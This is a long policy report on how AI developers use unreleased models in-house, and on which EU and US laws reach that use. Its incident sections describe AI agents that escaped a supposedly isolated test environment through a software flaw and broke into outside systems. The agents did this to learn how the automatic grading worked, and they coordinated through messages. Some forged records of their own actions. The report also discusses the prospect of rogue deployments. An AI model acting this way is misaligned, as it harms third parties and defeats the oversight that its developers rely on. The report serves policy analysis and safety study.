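Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do, including whether it could help a criminal, and decides which safeguards the public version needs. Staff also use unreleased models for ordinary work. OpenAI's employees used GPT-4 for programming, sales and customer support before its public launch in March 2023.

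By 2026 developers were also using their models to build better AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the independent AI evaluator METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR later spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it.

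The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

METR saw performance data for both released and unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

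### Weaker safeguards than the public versions

Unreleased models often run with fewer safeguards than the products customers buy. OpenAI describes the difference in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Its public products have filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and standing instructions for an agent to stay within its task. Customers can also have a second model review risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI often leaves these protections out of research and testing.

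A developer testing the most a model can do has good reason to remove the filters, because it will learn little if a filter stops the model halfway. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. Instead of filters, it relied on closed environments that were supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and the company's other systems.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software from its public coding product. In these preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These are OpenAI's own results, and it knew by then what to look for. But they suggest that an inspector who examined only the version for sale could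 badly underestimate how dangerous the same model is when used in-house.

### How long before release?

The wait can be shorter than GPT-4's six months. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Only selected organisations got access at that point, so the wait was longer for everyone else.

More recent intervals are hard to measure because developers do not routinely publish the date when staff first get a model. The technical report gives a clue about the interval for Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model at the time. By 19 July OpenAI was testing a different model from the same family, and it still had not released Astra when it published the report on 26 August, more than five weeks later. OpenAI had delayed the release while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before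 Hugging Face breach*. Such a delay protects customers but lengthens the in-house period unless the developer also stops using the model.

OpenAI never released the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so there was no interval between internal use and release to measure. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. A safety check tied to release would never have taken place, however long before release the law required it.

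### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed material from the internet to finish its task, but it was not allowed internet access. It tried to get round the restriction and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and agents had begun leaving one another messages, which OpenAI had not intended. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

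On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' heavy activity then knocked out an internal service on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the software flaw to its supplier. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

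The May attempts would have been easy to miss among a huge number of training runs. The July outage was much harder to dismiss, but staff seem to have treated it mainly as a security flaw to fix. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Starting on 8 July, agents left their test environment and reached the public internet. OpenAI's report gives the sequence that followed:

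| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents |
| 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face |
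| 21 | OpenAI told the public |
| 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the first announcement did not identify OpenAI as the source. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

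The alert on 19 July came from a monitoring tool that had detected agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not their earlier attack on Hugging Face. Without the second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the first. The company stopped the tests only after the alert, about a week after the break-in.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and other credentials, read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. At first Hugging Face could not tell whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI's later report describes agents downloading a private file from a user's account and copying parts of private datasets, some of which they placed in public repositories.

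Agents also misused an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Axios reports that they read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its own customers' data. Nobody has reported physical injury, and OpenAI's report does not give the cost of the investigation and repairs.

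Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to agents trying to score well on a test that included impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal runs, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, took part with reduced safeguards, but the research model was the main cause. OpenAI gave outside investigators 1,196 records of agents that had used the main message channel, and 1,074 of those records came from the research model.

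Whether any AI law covered the incident is a separate question. In August, after OpenAI had disclosed its role, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI had planned two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They interviewed nine researchers and reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent records, which included the agents' written reasoning.

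METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. This finding corrects a common explanation, also given in OpenAI's report, that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. They could already produce the required answers within hours of making contact. Some agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small successful forgeries. Investigators therefore cannot assume that an agent's log is accurate.

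METR and Redwood focused on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to improve them. They could not run the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

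OpenAI paid no fee but supplied computing credits, of which the investigators used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR could disclose that it had done so. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. The review is strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but it cannot show whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May or June.

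### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

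OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in. It emailed the notice to an address for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. On 24 September, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had made the breach public.

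OpenAI told the government agency it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept access to the server. The known damage was smaller than at Hugging Face, but the agency went twelve weeks without knowing about a flaw in its portal that an attacker could have used.

The published accounts do not establish whether the model was unreleased. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation" and refers to more than one government website. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the agent a research model, and Information Age reports that it lacked the safeguards public models usually have. These descriptions suggest an unreleased model but would also fit a commercial one running without its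 protections, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in July. Either way, OpenAI was using its own technology in-house when the harm occurred.

### Incidents at other times and companies

OpenAI did not disclose every incident promptly. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and unnamed employees said they had known about the agents' activity for weeks.

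In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's count of 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. The count includes break-ins as well as cases where agents faked results or acted against their users' wishes.

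All these numbers depend on what developers detect and choose to reveal, or on what reporters uncover. A company that searches its records thoroughly may appear to have more incidents than one that does not look.

### Forecasts about automated research and power

The break-ins are documented harm. Larger fears about in-house models concern events that have not happened, and the evidence for them is indirect.

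One fear is that agents could escape their developer's control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from its study of the four companies that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The Hugging Face incident came close to this, because hundreds of agents spent days on a project that nobody had assigned. But they were running in tests that OpenAI had started and was able to stop once it noticed. The incident is good evidence that agents can go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that they could keep running after people tried to shut them down.

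If better AI speeds up AI research, and that research produces still better AI, the gains could compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study, and was giving a personal opinion. The extrapolation assumes that each improvement keeps producing enough further acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but that is a judgement about the future, and its estimate of the current speed-up is also uncertain.

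Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, defined roughly as a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to automated research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its S-1, the document a firm files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate early-warning threshold. METR thinks the company's models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed that one, but it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

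Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could use automated research to gain great economic power out of public view, and eventually threaten democratic institutions. The company would need a large lead that rivals could not quickly close, and a way to turn that lead into power over markets or governments. METR's estimate for Anthropic is relevant to how fast a lead might grow, but it does not show that any company has gained such power or tried to misuse it.

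## Which AI laws reach a model that never leaves its developer?

California's frontier AI law places some duties on models that a developer uses only in-house. The EU's AI Act may too, but none of its articles settles the matter, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A bill in the US Congress would let officials demand information about in-house models, but the bill's ban would apply only when a model left its developer's custody.

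### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can do many different tasks. An AI system is a working tool, usually a model combined with additions such as a chat window or permission to run commands.

The EU AI Act has different triggers for AI systems and general-purpose models, as Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. It applies to providers that place a system on the Union market or put it into service there. For general-purpose models, the article on scope mentions only placing on the market. Placing a system or model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to someone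 else or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

A developer that gives its staff in Dublin an in-house coding agent has therefore probably put a system into service. This alone has little effect, because the Act imposes few obligations on most systems. Its strict rules for systems cover high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and writing code is not normally one of them.

The duties that matter most to frontier developers apply to models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. So the dispute over in-house use is mostly about whether a developer can place a model on the market without letting anyone outside the company use it.

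### The argument for covering in-house models

Pistillo's best argument relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the EU AI Act. Under this recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model can do little for staff without tools, data and permissions, and once it has these it is part of a system. On this reading, a developer places a model on the market when its staff in the EU begin to use it through an internal tool. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and think the Act would then cover most of the general-purpose models that developers use for real work in-house.

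Pistillo also considers whether "placing on the market" could cover in-house use, but doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the words. The argument for this reading is that a commercial activity need not be a sale, and the EU's deforestation regulation defines the term to include use in a trader's own business. But the reading would leave little difference between the Act's two triggers.

The other reading, that the Act excludes in-house general-purpose models, would have an odd result. The Act could still apply to a simple program that a developer uses to sort invoices, but not to the developer's most capable in-house model.

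Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, raises this question about OpenAI's research model and warns companies not to assume that anything kept in-house is out of scope.

The argument has two weak points. First, it relies on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses this same rule to discount a different recital that would have widened a research exemption. Second, the article on scope lists putting into service as a trigger for systems but, in the same sentence, omits it for models. A court could conclude that the legislators intended the difference.

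The other weak point is geography, because the Act applies only if the system or its output is used in the Union. Pistillo's example of the second case is a foreign developer that runs a research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe. A developer that kept both the system and its results in California would have a good argument that the Act did not apply.

### Purely internal processes

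Recital 97 also supports the opposite conclusion. It exempts a developer's own model from the duties on models only if the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if the use does not affect people's rights.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give examples of placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include offering a model through a cloud service, building it into a public chatbot and using it for internal processes. Pistillo cites the last example to support the view that the Act covers internal use. Weil, another law firm, reads the guidelines together with the recital and concludes that the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights.

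Much then depends on the word "essential". A model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to that product, and the argument gets stronger as the developer relies on the model more. An experimental model used by a few researchers is much less likely to qualify, even if it is more dangerous. The test therefore measures how important a model is to the business, which need not match how much harm it could do.

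### The research and military exclusions

One of the Act's two research exclusions, Article 2(6), covers a system or model if scientific research and development is the only reason why someone built it and put it into service. A developer can use such a model indefinitely without coming under the Act.

The Act does not define scientific research, but it treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo takes the distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar one. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can include trials in a full-scale plant. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would be scientific research. Using AI to speed up work on the next commercial model would be product research, so the exclusion would not apply.

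By contrast, a recital in EU data protection law gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. A developer could argue that the AI Act should use the same meaning, but it would still have to show that science was the model's only purpose. That would be difficult if the model also helped to build products.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before anyone places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. If in-house use counts as putting a model into service, the exclusion ends when the developer's staff start relying on the model for their work. If only release counts, the exclusion could last for the whole life of a model that is never released.

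The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private companies or public bodies. A developer that built a system solely for a defence ministry would be outside the Act, much as the contractors at the American weapons plants needed no licence. Because the purpose must be exclusive, an in-house model that also did ordinary commercial work would not qualify.

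### Models on their way to release

Pistillo warns against confusing a model that will eventually go on sale with one that never will. When the Act covers a model, its provider's duties can begin well before release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets or will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show they comply, makes the early duties more specific. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

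But the code applies only to models that the Act already covers. Kwon and Casper also point out that a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the developer places the model on the market. For a purely in-house model, the regulator's main document would be the developer's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Someone who read only the framework would know how OpenAI planned to test its models, but not what its research model could do.

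### Was the Hugging Face research model covered?

Under Pistillo's argument, the Act covered OpenAI's research model if staff had put it into service in the Union and if it was not solely for scientific research. OpenAI's description of it as an "internal-only research model" does not settle whether it met any of these conditions. The model ran commands with software tools, so it was clearly part of a system. But only a few staff used it, and its agents were taking a test during the break-in.

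The incident happened during a test, which supports the view that the Act did not apply. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

However, the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes a supposedly closed environment. The Act defines real-world testing as testing that a developer arranges outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly fits an escape. But if the exclusion still applies after an escape, the developer keeps the legal protection of a laboratory even though its laboratory has failed to contain the model.

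The rights condition in recital 97 might also bring the model within the Act. Agents downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account, so the model's use arguably affected someone's rights. But if that brought the model within the Act, it did so only after the break-in, too late for the risk assessment that might have prevented it.

OpenAI may have had a duty to report the Hugging Face incident regardless of how the law treats the research model. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved, was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI had to report any serious incident involving it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It is much less clear whether a developer would have to report a break-in by an unreleased model alone.

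### What the Commission has said and done

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests mainly covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give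 outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after making it public.

The last topic assumes that a model is released, but the first is relevant to in-house use. Virkkunen later told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

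On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speech in Dublin that day. Lawyers responded that the Act does not cover testing because of its research exclusion.

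The AI Office has reason to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their security in general because both sell other models in Europe. These requests therefore do not show that the Commission considers the research model covered. The AI Office would have less reason to question a company that sold nothing in Europe and used a powerful model only in-house. In September, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify as soon as possible how it interprets the exclusion for testing.

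OpenAI's reports to the AI Office do not settle the question either. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in, but a company may file a report as a precaution without accepting that it had to. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident by mid-September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers had revealed that incident, in which OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

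Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. OpenAI may have filed the report between the two articles.

Part of the difficulty is the Act's definition of "serious", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Agents can take over a small website without clearly causing any of these. The Code of Practice also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and Kwon and Casper think this applies even if the model is never released. That again assumes that the Act covers the model.

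### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a model can qualify before anyone decides whether to release it. The heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The statute defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, so it need not publish one for a model it keeps in-house.

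Separate duties cover internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models in-house, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. It must review its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

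Kwon and Casper criticise the statute for not defining "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much work it does or how much the company relies on it. OpenAI's research model had few human users but ran as many agents, so a developer that counted people and one that counted computing time could reasonably disagree about whether the model was used extensively.

The duty to report incidents also applies in-house. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state and must say whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the threshold for a critical safety incident is high. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths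 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

The Hugging Face break-in involved no reported injuries and no known damage on that scale. Its best chance of qualifying is under a third category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Some agents falsified records of their own actions during a hacking test that was not designed to elicit deception. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that small forgeries in a test log did not. On the known facts, the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal would be even harder to fit into the definition.

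This seems a serious weakness. If a developer lost control of hundreds of agents for days and they hacked another company, the developer might not have to tell the state. Even when the duty applies, the developer must report to the government rather than to the victim, so the duty alone would not have alerted Australia's Medicare agency any sooner.

The public cannot easily find out what California has received, because the summaries are confidential and the statute exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but without identifying the companies. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

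### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of "deploy" and its rules on internal use are nearly identical to California's, and it also leaves "extensively" undefined. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
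| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement with a state office and renew it every two years |
| Protection for employees who raise concerns | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act |

New York's registration duty applies before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, so development alone can trigger it. Officials will learn from the register which companies the law covers, but not which models those companies have in-house. The Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

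Illinois has taken a similar approach. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act names development as a trigger. It adds that the core disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment, and that the laws cover earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. Audits could correct one weakness of California's system, where officials have only the company's own summary, but their value would depend on whether auditors could examine unreleased models.

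### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy. If the department asked, developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

This duty would apply to anyone developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think in-house research could arguably qualify. In *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Supreme Court let Congress regulate wheat that never left a farm, which supports the view that Congress has the power to regulate such research. It is less clear whether this bill uses that power, since its wording is less explicit than the wheat statute's definition of "market".

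The bill's ban is narrower, stopping a developer only from deploying a system without having complied with the testing programme. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that nothing in the bill would effectively enforce the duty to participate against a company that kept its system in-house. The department would have to ask for the materials, and it might not know the system existed.

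The Hugging Face incident would probably not have counted as deployment, because OpenAI did not release the research model or give anyone else access to it, even though the agents reached outside systems. A model can therefore act on outside systems while legally remaining in its developer's custody.

US lawmakers have also proposed a "kill switch" requirement, under which developers would have to be able to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI could already stop its tests in July but was slow to notice the break-in, so a kill switch would have helped only with better monitoring or reporting. A reporting duty that exempted structured tests might not have covered this incident, because the agents escaped during one.

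In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself cannot repeal a state law, but a successful challenge could remove duties on internal use that no federal statute replaces.

### Testing the three gaps against 2026

Kwon and Casper completed their analysis in January 2026, before the summer's incidents. The first gap they identified was uncertainty about scope, and the dispute over the research model has confirmed it. They were more confident than some later commentators that Article 2(8) would not exempt in-house use. Their argument is stronger for a model that staff rely on for everyday work than for one being tested.

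The second gap is that regulators tend to assess a product at fixed points, while a developer can keep retraining an in-house model and giving it new tools. Each change may look too small to require a new assessment, and under the European code and both state laws the developer largely decides which changes matter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about nine weeks after a first failed attempt to reach the internet, so a quarterly summary could have come too late or been out of date.

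More frequent assessments might still not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had missed the significance of the earlier warnings. If OpenAI had sent the state a summary at the end of June, officials could have learned from it only what the company's staff had understood by then.

The third gap is a lack of information. Kwon and Casper argue that external products generate complaints, research and news coverage, whereas internal use produces no such signals. The incidents of 2026 partly contradict this, because in-house agents with internet access leave traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, and independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems activity.

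But those traces appeared only after the agents had acted, and they did not always identify the developer. Once the incidents were public, the AI Office knew which companies to question, so its new powers were more useful than they would have been for a model nobody outside the developer knew about.

An in-house model that writes code or designs experiments without touching anyone else's systems leaves no such traces. METR's study of such work at Anthropic depended on access the company chose to give. SB 53 entitles California to a summary of the catastrophic risks from this kind of work, but does not require Anthropic to include the underlying test results.

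## How far do the historical cases carry over to AI?

The table shows how many years passed between the law or exemption that created each historical gap and the step that at least partly closed it.

| Rule and its trigger | What fell outside | What exposed the gap | Years from rule to closure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: notice only for substances made with a commercial purpose (1976) | GenX that arose as a byproduct | River samples published in 2016 | Not closed after 50 | Byproducts treated as waste |
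| Chemicals: shorter review for low volumes (1985) | Hundreds of PFAS | A petition by campaigners, 2022 | 39, for new PFAS | Approvals already granted |
| Select agents: registration on transfer (1996) | Laboratories that only held or used them | Anthrax letters, 2001 | 6 | Unlisted pathogens |
| Recombinant DNA: conditions on federal grants (1976) | Privately funded laboratories | A federal committee's review, 1977 | Not closed after 50 | Most private research |
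| Medical devices: commercial distribution, and FDA's restraint (1976) | Tests made and used in one laboratory | Growth of national laboratories; FDA's case studies, 2015 | Not closed after 50 | Outside review before first use |
| Investment advisers: registration from fifteen clients (1940) | Most hedge fund managers | LTCM, 1998 | 70 | Family offices |
| Hazardous waste: DOE treated its weapons plants as exempt (1976) | Chemical waste at Y-12 and similar sites | Mercury figures, 1983 | 8 | Radioactive material |
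| Reactor licensing: private owners only (1954) | Nuclear safety at weapons plants | Plutonium found outside Rocky Flats after a 1969 fire | Not closed after 72 | Nuclear safety at the same sites |

Four of the eight gaps have at least partly closed, after 6 to 70 years. The other four have stayed open for half a century or more.

These figures overstate how slowly lawmakers react, because for much of that time nobody had shown them a problem. Congress extended the select agent rules about nine months after the first anthrax letters, and a judge applied the waste law to Y-12 eleven months after the mercury figures came out. Congress took longer with hedge funds, acting twelve years after LTCM's rescue and only after a much larger financial crisis.

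The new rule usually covered only what had caused alarm, such as listed microbes, PFAS or chemical waste. Officials could often have acted earlier under another law, as with GenX and the Reedley laboratory, but they did not know about the activity. Changing the trigger would not have helped much in those cases unless it also made officials aware of the activity.

### What the choice of cases hides

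Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often in-house exemptions cause harm. The list of famous disasters could look the same whether one exempt plant in ten poisoned its neighbours or one in ten thousand. Calculating the rate would require counts of exempt activities and of the harm they did, and regulators rarely have either. FDA came closest for medical tests, with twenty case studies and an estimate of 79,114 tests, but it picked the cases, so dividing one number by the other would not give a rate of harm.

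A gap in the rules does not always lead to the harm people fear. Officials have known since 1977 that privately funded recombinant DNA research falls into such a gap, and Congress never closed it, but the feared epidemic has not happened. The table also leaves out harm that nobody traced to its source, which biases it toward understating harm. GenX, for example, had been flowing into the Cape Fear River for decades before anyone measured it.

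The choice of comparison also affects which remedy people propose. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) describes risk regulation as a "legal transplant" that could come from several older fields, and identifies at least four models that hold companies to account in different ways. Someone who compares AI to a reactor will probably think of licences, while someone who compares it to a hedge fund will think of disclosure. Stix and colleagues concentrated on pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides because they judged those industries most like AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm could spread. That choice is reasonable for people planning for very advanced systems, but it would be circular to cite it as evidence that AI is as dangerous as a pathogen.

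### How harm gets out

The documented harm from in-house models has spread over network connections. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach an internal service for downloading approved software. Agents used an unknown flaw in that service to reach other OpenAI systems and then the internet. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that this connection meant the environment had never been truly isolated. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect the kind of systems she audited from the internet.

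The 2007 foot-and-mouth leak at Pirbright is the closest match. The virus probably escaped through drains that the site needed to operate. Unlike the virus, OpenAI's agents kept trying to get out. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) complain in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that OpenAI gave the agents all the time and computing power they needed to break out, without monitoring them. A barrier good enough to prevent accidental leaks may therefore not contain an agent.

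LTCM and Archegos are misleading comparisons for AI. Their banks had chosen to trade with them, knew they were taking a risk, and could demand collateral or refuse to lend. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

### What outsiders can see

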